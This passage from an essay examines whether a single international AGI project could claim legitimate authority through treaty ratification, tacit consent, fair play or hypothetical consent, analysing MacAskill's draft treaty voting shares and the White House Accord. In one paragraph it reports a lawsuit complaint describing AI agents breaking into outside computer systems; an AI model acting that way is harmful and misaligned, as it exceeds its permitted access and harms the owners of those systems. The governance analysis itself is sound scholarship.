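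Locke's objection depends on how much power a treaty hands over. An agreement to ban certain training runs and admit inspectors is ordinary lawmaking, and most people would let a parliament make it for them. But a treaty hands over the lawmaking power itself if it lets a project decide how everyone will live after superintelligence. Even a treaty limited to bans and inspections could lead to the project holding that power if the project won a decisive strategic advantage.

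### How many ratifications would be enough

Article 34 goes against the idea that a large enough group of states can authorise a project to rule the rest. The best precedent for it is the United Nations. In 1948 militants in Jerusalem murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator, and the UN wanted to claim compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member. The International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the UN could do so, because fifty states, the vast majority at the time, had been able to create an organisation whose legal existence non-members also had to accept.

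That is still far short of a right to rule outsiders. You have to accept that your neighbours' housing association exists, and you may have to pay damages if you injure its gardener, but it cannot charge you fees. Article 2(6) of the UN Charter goes a little further by requiring the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as is necessary for peace and security. Lawyers disagree about whether this places any duty on the non-members themselves. Switzerland, which did not join until 2002, maintained in 1966 that the UN's sanctions against Rhodesia did not bind it, and then chose to restrict its trade with Rhodesia. The question matters less now because nearly every state has joined the UN.

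An AGI project could try a similar argument, since an unsafe superintelligence would threaten everyone's security. Its case would be stronger if it, too, had the support of almost every state, and if it claimed authority only over dangerous training.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a project that would claim exactly this much authority over outsiders, at least at first. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would make cloud-computing companies block any training run that used more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Membership would be open to all, and the members would share the benefits.

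The proposal would outlaw advanced AI development outside MAGIC, but under Article 34 the treaty could outlaw it only in the countries that signed. For the others, Hausenloy and colleagues rely on export controls that would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. If those controls worked, states outside the treaty could not build advanced AI, though they would have no duty to refrain. MAGIC's monopoly would thus rest partly on consent and partly on its members' control of the chip supply. The paper sets aside political feasibility.

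A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), claims that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. But in the paper's description, innovation goes ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have judged it safe. Some of those leaders would be dictators, and the experts would be unelected. Open membership for states is fairer than restricted membership, but it doesn't make a project democratic.

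### The terms of MacAskill's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for ratification is the plain-English draft treaty that MacAskill published through Forethought in January 2026. He presents it as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the English-speaking countries that share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to the chip supply. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Other countries and very large companies could become ordinary members by buying equity.

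In round numbers, the United States has 345 million people, Japan 123 million, Germany 84 million, the United Kingdom 69 million, South Korea 52 million, Canada 40 million, Australia 27 million, the Netherlands 18 million and New Zealand 5 million. Together they have 763 million people, about 9 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion. Even if all nine ratified and each ratification amounted to its people's consent, about 7.5 billion people would not have consented.

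Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. They would also have to let the project check that such a model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The compute limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal, and the project could change it later.

Non-members can choose whether to stay in "good standing", which requires that they have verifiably not tried to exceed the limit without permission and have not attacked members, by cyber attack or otherwise. Countries in good standing would receive part of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members could buy the most advanced chips. Countries that lost good standing would lose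 all of these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade.

This design avoids Article 34 because the treaty only sets out how members will treat Bolivia if it does or doesn't train large models. Bolivia has no legal duty under the treaty and can choose either. But a country that stays below the limit to keep its trade has not accepted the project's authority, any more than a shopkeeper who closes early because of a gang has accepted the gang as the police. Nor has it accepted an obligation in writing, as the Vienna Convention would require.

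The Forethought draft also has no withdrawal clause. A founding state that wanted to leave would need the consent of all the others, or would have to show that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, perhaps by citing the draft's description of its arrangements as interim. It would also struggle to justify leaving on the grounds that circumstances had changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows that argument only for changes the parties did not foresee, and the parties to this treaty would have foreseen an intelligence explosion.

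### Who would hold the votes

Equity determines votes under the draft. The United States gets 52 per cent, and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. A further 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. The last 23 per cent is for sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

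The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as the core of the plan, because giving other countries influence over only a few decisions makes the project more acceptable to the United States and less likely to become too bureaucratic. These few important decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include the limits on the AI's constitution, the release of model weights, whether a non-member is in good standing, and amendments to the treaty.

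At first sight 52 per cent falls well short of two-thirds. But suppose companies buy all of the 23 per cent, and suppose that equity without a vote drops out of the count. Only 77 percentage points of equity then carry votes, and the American share is

52 / 77 = 67.5 per cent

which is just above two-thirds (66.7 per cent). The United States could then make every major decision alone. The same thing would happen at the start, before anyone had bought the equity for sale, unless unsold shares also counted towards the total. The draft doesn't settle how to count non-voting shares, nor whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes.

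| Who buys the 23 per cent | Does the 10 per cent vote? | Equity that votes | US share of the vote | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Companies and individuals | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies and individuals | No | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If the 10 per cent votes, the United States would fall below two-thirds again once countries bought more than one percentage point of the equity for sale. If it doesn't vote, countries would have to buy more than 11 points.

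As another safeguard, the main text of the Forethought note also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to win over at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule, perhaps by oversight, and one extra sentence would restore it. But states ratify the text of a treaty, and the appendix as it stands might let one member rewrite the arrangement by itself. MacAskill also wants every founder's leaders to have access to a kill switch for the project's data centres, and he would like the encrypted model weights to be split among the founders. Those measures could restrain the United States whatever the voting rules, but the appendix leaves them out too.

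Restoring the rule would protect the founders from the United States, but it would not protect anyone else. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent of the equity, so they would have slightly more than two-thirds of the vote even if every other share voted. Brazil and Nigeria could join, pay and vote against the founders on every major question, and they would lose each time if the founders voted together.

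States sometimes accept unequal votes. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has enough votes to block the biggest decisions, though it can't pass them alone. Countries that join the Fund know this, and they can leave. A state that joined the AGI project would agree in advance to amendments it might oppose, because the draft replaces the Vienna Convention's default rule that an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

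### Why MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies

In the Forethought note, MacAskill calls the membership he proposes "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He adds that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, when the alternative is a single country making every decision.

In Forethought's note on world government, he and Hadshar give further reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for one might lead the United States to go ahead alone. They also think the gain in representation would be small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people represented is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. Most of the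 beings whose lives are at stake are future people, animals or digital minds, and neither arrangement would represent them. They also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

The point about feasibility is strong. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A government that holds this view is very unlikely to put its AI companies under a world parliament.

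The other reasons concern how well the project would turn out, and they do little to show that anyone has consented. Counting in orders of magnitude may be sensible for getting a variety of moral views among those in charge, but it treats 7.5 billion people as negligible when each of them has the same claim to be asked as any American. The survey is a fair reason to worry about what a global electorate might choose, but it doesn't show that someone in Jakarta who would like a strong leader for Indonesia has accepted one from Washington.

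MacAskill and Hadshar also reject the rule of one country, one vote, because around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Their objection also applies to the draft treaty. If the 10 per cent carries votes, and every country outside the founding group is in good standing but buys nothing, each American would have over a hundred times the voting weight of the average person in those countries. If those countries bought all of the 23 per cent, the ratio would still be about 34 to 1. Americans would also have about four times the voting weight of citizens of the other founding countries.

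Many governments would probably refuse such terms or try to renegotiate them. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements made there and at the Security Council by leaders from outside the main AI powers. Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have the chance to shape the rules. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping". India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and objected to any arrangement that lets some people limit what everyone else can create. Open membership and more votes might satisfy Barbados but would not satisfy Milei.

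### The White House Accord

No government has yet put a treaty for a single AGI project to its parliament. On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios's warning, the United States government chose a much lighter instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

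In a voluntary safety pact, the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The pact creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

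Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. If it binds anyone morally, it binds the people who signed it, as a promise does. Unlike a constitution, it sets up no power over people who didn't sign. It isn't a treaty either, because only one state took part. If one of the six companies later built AGI ahead of everyone else, it could not cite the accord as permission from the world, or even from America. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing and reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be good.

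### Whether fear of being left behind is duress

A treaty would carry more weight than the accord, provided states ratified it freely. MacAskill says in the Forethought note that states might ratify his treaty because a solo American project would shut them out of control over AGI and much of its benefit, and at worst would put them at risk of "total disempowerment". So they would join partly out of fear. But fear does not by itself invalidate consent, as the patient with the burst appendix showed. It matters who created the danger and whether they had a right to create it.

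Suppose a farmer on a dry plain plans to drill a well so deep that it will empty everyone else's. He offers his neighbours a small share of the water if they let him manage the whole village's supply. Their fear is the same whoever owns the water under the plain, but ownership determines whether he is making a generous offer or a threat. The offer is generous if the water is his to take, but if it belongs to all of them, he is threatening to take their water and selling some of it back.

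An American government that offered membership in the project would be in the farmer's position. Countries are generally free to invent things that make others poorer by comparison, and inventing the steam engine was not a threat. But no country has a right to make itself master of the others. If AGI is likely to be only a very profitable technology, the invitation to join is an offer, even on stingy terms. If it is likely to bring a decisive strategic advantage, membership would relieve a danger that the United States had no right to create. The danger used to justify a powerful single project therefore also weakens states' consent to it, because the greater the danger, the less free they are to refuse.

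The threat of losing trade can also weaken a state's consent. A baker may refuse to serve you, and you can go to another. But if he owns the only bakery on an island and sells bread only to people who accept him as mayor, their acceptance means very little. Today a country without the best AI models can still do business, but if the project's AI came to do most of the world's work, exclusion from AI-related trade would be ruinous. Export controls on one dangerous product would put much less pressure on a country, particularly if the project still sold it medicines and food.

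One benefit in MacAskill's draft, a promise not to use AI to violate a country's sovereignty, is harder to defend because it goes only to countries in good standing. The UN Charter already forbids states to threaten or use force against one another's territory or independence, so the project would be offering as a reward something it owed to every country. A country might well read the withheld promise as a threat of force. If it ratified for that reason, Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties could make the treaty void. Making the promise unconditional could solve the problem.

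Other states could also threaten the United States. MacAskill lists "sticks" that might persuade it to share control, including withholding the machines that make advanced chips, cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and even war. Withholding the machines would be economic pressure, which would leave the treaty valid. But if the United States ratified because its allies had threatened to bomb its data centres, the treaty could be void under the same article.

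### Is the consent of states enough?

Some philosophers think state consent can ground authority where individual consent can't. The legal philosopher Matthew Lister defends a limited version of this view on Lockean grounds. He argues that ordinary people can't easily refuse their own government, but states have lawyers, diplomats and time, and can usually decline a treaty and carry on much as before. Actual consent is therefore a realistic way to legitimate much of international law, even if it fails to legitimate a government's authority over its own citizens. Lister makes an exception for a few basic prohibitions, such as the ban on genocide, which bind states whether or not they agree.

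Lister's argument fits a treaty on postage very well, because a country that refuses to join can carry on much as before. It fits an AGI project less well, because a country that stayed out of a project with a decisive strategic advantage could not do so. The argument would support a treaty that states joined early, while they could still refuse without losing much, and would support it most strongly if they could leave.

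Rawls also gives consent a role in international law, but he counts only the consent of "well-ordered peoples", who have either liberal or "decent" governments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A dictator's ratification in exchange for surveillance tools would therefore not count. The legal scholar Samantha Besson gives consent a smaller role. She does not think that international law gets its authority from consent, but she argues that when states reasonably disagree about what the law should be, a democratic state's refusal can exempt it, because overriding the refusal would override its citizens' equal say. On her view, India's refusal to join a project would carry some weight even if the project were legitimate in general.

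The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that state consent is neither sufficient nor necessary for legitimacy. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks it is not sufficient because states are often the worst violators of human rights, so an international order must also meet an independent standard of minimal justice. He thinks it is not necessary because international law already contains many obligations that bind governments without their agreement, and these are legitimate if they are compatible with that standard. He is less troubled by unequal voting than by the growing power of a technocratic elite that doesn't answer to ordinary people. An AGI project's board would be a good example of such an elite, even if every state had an equal vote on it.

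Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane later added two objections that apply directly to an AGI treaty. Weak states often consent because strong states have made the consequences of refusing too severe. And even in democracies, the chain from voters to officials at an international body is so long that voters have little control over those officials. Buchanan and Keohane still require the continuing consent of democratic states that respect human rights. They also want an institution to avoid serious injustice, to bring benefits that people could not otherwise get, and to give outsiders enough information to challenge what it does.

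These requirements are demanding, but a modest project could meet them. A body that inspected data centres, published its findings and let members leave would have a reasonable chance. A project that nobody could leave or check would fail, however many states had ratified it at the start, because states that can no longer withdraw their consent are not still consenting in any useful sense.

Buchanan's point that some rules bind without consent might support a ban on unsafe superintelligence, but it does not establish the single project's authority. If releasing an unsafe superintelligence is as bad as its critics fear, a ban on it might one day be like the ban on genocide, which no country can opt out of and which exempts no one. Such a ban would apply to the project as well as to its rivals. It would not justify letting nine countries build superintelligence while forbidding Brazil to, or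 letting the nine decide what the superintelligence does afterwards. The project would still need Brazil's agreement or some other argument to justify those powers.

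## Tacit consent: use, residence, silence and the acceptance of benefits

If a single AGI project arrives, most people will never ratify a treaty or vote in a referendum on it, but nearly everyone will use its products, go on living in a country that has joined it, or hear about it and say nothing. If such conduct counted as agreement, the project could claim the consent of billions of people without asking any of them. Defenders of ordinary governments have made the same kind of claim for centuries, because hardly anyone has expressly consented to a government.

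### Locke on lodgers and travellers

In section 119 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that anyone who owns or enjoys any part of a government's territory thereby consents to obey its laws, even without saying so. This applies to the heir to an estate, a lodger who takes a room for a week, a traveller on the highway and, in effect, anyone who is in the territory.

Consent given so easily commits people to little. The obligation begins and ends with the enjoyment, so a landowner who has consented only tacitly can sell his land and join another commonwealth, or found a new one on land that nobody holds. Someone who has consented expressly remains a subject unless the government is dissolved or expels him. Obeying the laws doesn't make anyone a member of the society either. A foreigner who spends his whole life abroad must follow the local laws, but this doesn't make him a member, just as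 following the rules of a house doesn't make a guest one of the family.

On Locke's account, a customer of an AGI project would have to follow its rules while she used its services, and could end the obligation by closing her account. But she may not have even this limited obligation. Locke thinks a government has jurisdiction over land because its members put their land under it when they joined. A project without founding members who did this has no territory for anyone to enjoy.

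### The boardroom and its conditions

The example of the chair who proposes a date and hears no objection comes from Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. In the full version, the chairman moves a compulsory meeting from its usual Thursday to Tuesday at eight. By staying silent, the directors give him a right to reschedule that he did not have before, and they take on an obligation to turn up. Silence here expresses consent just as shouting "aye" would. Simmons thinks it can do so only if five conditions hold:

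1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite period for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

The first three conditions rule out misunderstandings. The fourth would fail if directors could object only by performing a difficult feat, such as a back handspring, and the fifth would fail if the chairman jailed anyone who objected. But a director who keeps quiet because he wants a lift to the station has still consented.

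Simmons argues that Locke's travellers and lodgers meet hardly any of these conditions. He thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that bind people as if they had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though she never agreed to. If the traveller on the highway owes the government anything, it is for a similar reason, such as fairness or gratitude.

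### Hume's sleeping passenger

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* makes two objections to the argument from residence. The first is that people can consent only to what they think is up to them. People who grow up under an established government believe they were born owing it obedience, so it is absurd to infer consent from their staying. This reasoning would not at first apply to a new AGI project, since nobody would have grown up under it. But nobody would have asked the first generation for their consent either, which would give them another reason to think the matter was not up to them.

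Hume's second objection is that a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who would have to jump into the sea and drown to escape the captain. It would be silly to say that this man accepts the captain's rule by staying on board.

Thomas Christiano replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a terrible alternative does not always make consent void, as his examples of health insurance and surrendering soldiers show. He suspects that Hume's passenger seems not to consent largely because he was kidnapped. A state does not usually wrong people by governing the place where they are born, so a closer analogy would put the passenger on the ship through no fault of anyone aboard. If he then benefits from good order on the ship, and knows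 that it depends on people's obedience, he should realise that the others expect him to obey too. They can fairly take his staying as agreement.

Hume himself gave some support to this reply. Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), a course handout, pairs the ship example with a passage from his earlier *Treatise*, where he argues that a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee must pay it, although his case is not so different from that of a man who promises money to a robber.

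A ship's passenger probably should obey the captain in a storm. He ought to help with the pumps even if he announces every morning that he does not accept the captain's authority, so his duty can't come from having agreed. As Christiano recognizes, consent theory is attractive because it lets people refuse for their own reasons, but treating residence as binding on everyone who stays ignores those reasons.

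An AGI project would have trouble using the revised story anyway. People would already be living under other governments when the project extended its power over them, so the project would be more like a captain who had sent out the kidnappers.

### Whether wanting to stay is enough

In *Consent by Residence*, Stephen Puryear (2019) defends the argument from residence against critics who say that residents do not intend to consent, do not know they are consenting, and do not stay freely.

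On intention, he describes arriving at a port terminal in Barbados where a sign said that anyone who entered consented to a search. He went in to get to Bridgetown, not to consent, but he could hardly have told the guards that they had no right to search him because he hadn't meant to agree. He also imagines a host who announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to let him charge their credit cards for the cleaning. A guest who hears this but gets caught up in conversation and is still there at half past ten has to pay.

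Puryear thinks the knowledge requirement is met if people should have known. Simmons concedes that a diner who orders a meal owes the price if he has no excuse for not knowing how restaurants work. Educated adults understand that they come under foreign laws when they travel, and Puryear thinks they can easily infer that staying at home puts them under their own country's laws in the same way.

Puryear's argument about freedom relies on a case of Locke's. A man wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He stays willingly, although he couldn't leave if he tried. Puryear concludes that people stay voluntarily if they want to stay, and that the vast majority of residents in liberal democracies do want to. He guesses that fewer than 10 per cent of people in the United States would rather be elsewhere and can't get out. He accepts that those people do not consent by staying,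 and neither do people who want to stay because they have been brainwashed.

The locked room example shows less than Puryear needs, because staying can count as consent only if leaving is a way to refuse. Suppose the man finds a note on the table saying that anyone who remains in the room agrees to do the landlord's laundry. He is still delighted to be there, but he hasn't agreed to do any laundry, because he would have stayed whatever the note said and had no way to refuse. The terminal and the party are different because Puryear could have gone back to his ship and the guest could have gone home.

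### Nowhere to go

Earlier defenders of the residence argument included an option to leave. In a passage of Plato's *Crito* that Simmons quotes, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult who dislikes the city may take his property and move to a colony or a foreign country. Locke allows a landowner to sell his estate and leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke held that even a properly founded government becomes illegitimate over time if it denies its citizens a right of exit or makes leaving very burdensome.

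Simmons doubts that a right to leave is enough. A state could pay poor emigrants' fares, but they could not take their homes, families and friends with them. For most people, emigration may be bad enough to fail the fifth condition, even if the government they want to escape is a tyranny. Emigrants also only exchange one state for another, though that exchange is worth something, since a dissident who moves from Belarus to Poland escapes the government she objects to.

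A single project with worldwide reach would take away even the option of leaving. Wherever the dissident went, she would find the same authority over AI and depend on the same systems for her living. Locke's emigrants needed land that was free and unpossessed. No such land is left on Earth, and a project with superintelligence would probably reach the Moon before any emigrants could.

Puryear's test gives an odd result for a world government. Nearly everyone wants to stay on Earth, whoever governs it. If wanting to stay were enough to make residence count as consent, almost all of humanity would consent to almost any world government. Puryear could exclude a government that brainwashed people, but not one that merely governed badly. He limits his conclusion to liberal democracies, partly because most people in them want to be there, but most people would also want to stay on Earth under an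 undemocratic world government.

People could partly escape a smaller project by moving. If nine countries joined, including Canada but not Brazil, someone in Canada could move to Brazil. But moving would do less to free her from the project's power if it could still inspect Brazil's data centres or cut off its trade.

### Five acts that might count as consent

Suppose a woman in Lagos asks the project's chatbot to improve a job application. She knows that she is using a product, but nothing indicates that anyone is asking for her obedience, so Simmons's first condition fails. The project could imitate the Barbados sign by stating on the login page that every user accepts its authority. If other companies sold models of similar quality, she could easily refuse, and her case would be a little like the one Hume called the truest tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country already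 knowing its laws. But if the project had a monopoly and employers expected applicants to use AI, refusing could leave her unable to earn a living. The condition on the Barbados sign was also connected with using the terminal. If the condition had been to accept being governed for life, nobody would have thought that visitors agreed to it by walking in. At most, the woman has a duty like that of Locke's lodger, who must keep the house rules during his stay. She must follow the project's rules while using the model, for instance by not writing malware with it.

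The second act is living in a state that joined the project. Suppose a man lives in Osaka when Japan ratifies the project's treaty. Even if Puryear is right that by living there he consents to the Japanese government's lawful actions, it doesn't follow that he has consented to the project. The guest who accepted a cleaning charge has not agreed to take orders from a stranger who buys the house during the stay. The man in Osaka stays because his job and his mother are there, and nobody has told him that staying after ratification will count as consent, or by what date he would have to leave to refuse.

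Silence is an even weaker basis for consent. If the project announced that it was taking charge of superintelligence, many people would never hear of it, and those who did would not know where to send an objection. Edward adapts the boardroom example by imagining a director who stops listening, and argues that people can consent without intending to. Even if he is right, the director took a seat on the board and so ought to have been paying attention, whereas a herder in Mongolia has accepted no role in the project that would create such a duty.

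The project could try to do better by messaging every phone in the world and giving people ninety days to reply "no". That would be like a company posting you a book and saying you owe the price unless you send it back. Under European Union consumer law, a customer who doesn't respond to such a delivery has not consented. As Brilmayer's window washer example showed, a stranger can't make your silence count as consent just by announcing that it does.

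Silence is weakest as evidence of consent when people are afraid to object. Hume imagines a usurper who keeps such strict discipline among his troops that nobody even murmurs against him for ten years. It would be absurd to say that the people, who hate him, have tacitly consented to his rule. An AGI project that could read everyone's messages might silence people just as thoroughly with far fewer soldiers.

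The fourth act is taking dividends or cheap access. MacAskill's draft treaty offers a share of the profits to countries in good standing, and a project might also pay individuals directly. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but few people would say that an Alaskan who spends hers has accepted the fund's managers as her rulers. The project could print on each cheque that cashing it meant consenting to the project's authority. A rich person could then refuse the money, but a translator who had lost her job to the project's AI might need it for the rent. The money would also look like compensation for her lost job, and accepting compensation for a harm does not give permission to repeat it, as when a pedestrian accepts a payout from the driver who hit him.

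Buying shares comes closest to meeting the conditions. If the project were a listed company open to foreign investors, a buyer would know she was making an agreement and could usually decline without losing much. She would accept the company's charter, and with it the risk of being outvoted. But she would be agreeing to how the company is run, not to how she is governed. Shareholders in an airline, for example, don't have to follow its instructions about where to travel. She might even have bought the shares to vote against the board.

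Share ownership is also a poor way to obtain humanity's consent. Many people hold shares only through a pension fund and couldn't name the companies in it. Others have no savings to invest, and the richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth. Shareholders' consent would not bind people who own no shares.

### What people who take benefits may owe

Some philosophers think that taking a benefit can create an obligation without consent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their liberty, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. Simmons sets out the more detailed version that Rawls gave in 1964. In Rawls's version, a cooperative scheme must be just and benefit everyone in it. It must also need nearly everyone's cooperation, require some sacrifice from each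 person, and allow a person to enjoy the results without doing his part. Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty of fair play to do his share.

Nozick thought this principle would let people force obligations on their neighbours. In his example, your neighbours find a public address system and use it to entertain the neighbourhood. Each of the 365 adults there, including you, is assigned a day to run it by playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick says you don't have to give up the day, because you might have preferred to have neither the entertainment nor the work. In his view, people can't simply give others a benefit and then demand something in return.

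Simmons replies that you have received the broadcasts but not accepted them. He calls them an "open" benefit, one you could avoid only by keeping your windows shut or otherwise changing how you live. He contrasts this with a neighbourhood that digs a well because its tap water is polluted. Jones votes against the well and refuses to pay for it, but secretly takes water from it at night. He has not consented to the scheme, and could say so even while filling his bucket, but he owes his neighbours a share of the work. People can accept open benefits too, but only if they take them willingly, know that the scheme provides them, and do not think it demands too much in return.

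Protection from an unsafe superintelligence would be an open benefit, like the protection police patrols give everyone in a street. Most people would receive it without accepting it. Access to the project's models would be different, because people would have to go and get it, like water from a well. But if the project sold access, a customer who had paid would owe it nothing more, just as she doesn't owe her baker obedience.

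Fair play fits a shared ban on dangerous training much better. Suppose most countries make a real sacrifice by giving up such training, while one government praises their restraint, relies on it, and secretly trains a model of its own. That government is behaving like Jones, even if it never signed the treaty. But on Hart's account, it owes its restraint to the other countries that hold back, not to the project's board. The project might also be the only participant not holding back, because it would be building what everyone else had agreed not to build.

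Simmons would also drop Rawls's requirement that the whole scheme be just, and ask each participant to carry burdens in proportion to the benefits it receives. A poorer country with a small share of the profits and restricted access to the models would then owe little. It might still have a duty not to wreck the ban, but fair play would give the project no general power to make laws for that country's people.

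### People who have said no

Matej Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, abandons residence as the basis for tacit consent and defines it as the absence of active dissent. Many people have objected, and on a view of this kind their objections matter a great deal.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and that people will keep control of the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no earlier open letter on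 AI safety had attracted a broader group.

These signatories have not tacitly accepted the development of superintelligence on the present terms, though some might still support a single project whose job was to enforce the ban. Their signatures do not show what everyone else thinks. Nor does failing to sign amount to consent, since most people who have not signed have probably never seen the statement. We should not count them all as consenting on Cíbik's definition without first checking that they had a real chance to dissent.

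The statement's second condition, public buy-in, is also weaker than consent, since a large majority in favour might satisfy it.

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits took their objection to court in San Francisco, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call the development of AGI or superintelligence itself unlawful, among other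 practices. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

The suit is about dangerous products, not anyone's right to rule, but it does put the plaintiffs' refusal on record. If they lose, they will still not have consented to what the companies do. The suit also shows how much harder it is to object under current arrangements than in the boardroom, where a director can raise a hand, since someone in Lagos or Osaka would need American lawyers to object as the plaintiffs have.

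Polls reach people who would never sign a petition or hire a lawyer. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5 per cent favoured the current fast development. The 64 per cent includes both people who might welcome a careful project and people who would reject any project.

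The questions in international polls have been vaguer. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned, 16 per cent were more excited and 42 per cent felt both equally. Someone who gave any of these answers could still accept or refuse a single AGI project.

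Answers to a poll are not consent, however well the question is worded. Simmons distinguishes consent from approval, which is an attitude. You may think the family next door is better run than your own without having agreed to do what its parents say. So if 90 per cent of people told a pollster they liked the idea of a single AGI project, the project would gain no authority over them. If 90 per cent disapproved, an engineer who had signed a contract to work there would still have her obligations, since people often regret promises that still bind them.

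## Hypothetical consent: what an agreement nobody made can show

A single AGI project would struggle to get everyone's actual consent, and polls and petitions suggest that many people would refuse. Its defenders might argue instead that people who refuse now would agree if they understood the danger. Philosophers have long defended governments this way, partly because hypothetical consent doesn't require a vote.

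### Who would agree, and to what

A claim of hypothetical consent is a claim that a particular person would agree to a particular thing under particular conditions. "Humanity would agree to an AGI project" is vague about all three. People might be agreeing to a ban on dangerous training or to a permanent world government. The conditions might be that people learn a few more facts, or that they become perfectly rational and want different things.

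*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Cynthia Stark, 2000) describes how philosophers usually specify the conditions under which imaginary choosers would consent. They make the choosers fully rational, so that each picks the most effective means to her ends. They give the choosers a motive, which for Hobbes is self-interest and for Rawls includes a wish to cooperate on terms that others can accept. They also decide what the choosers know, and some hide facts that might bias the choice, most famously behind a veil of ignorance. These decisions can settle the result in advance. Choosers who care only about staying alive would accept almost any project that promised safety, while those who care as much about governing themselves would accept fewer.

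Hypothetical consent is easy to confuse with actual consent to something that may never happen. In Stark's example, you agree to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still in the shop. You have really agreed, even if she never needs the lift. Likewise, a parliament that voted today to let a project take emergency measures if a dangerous AI escaped would have given actual consent.

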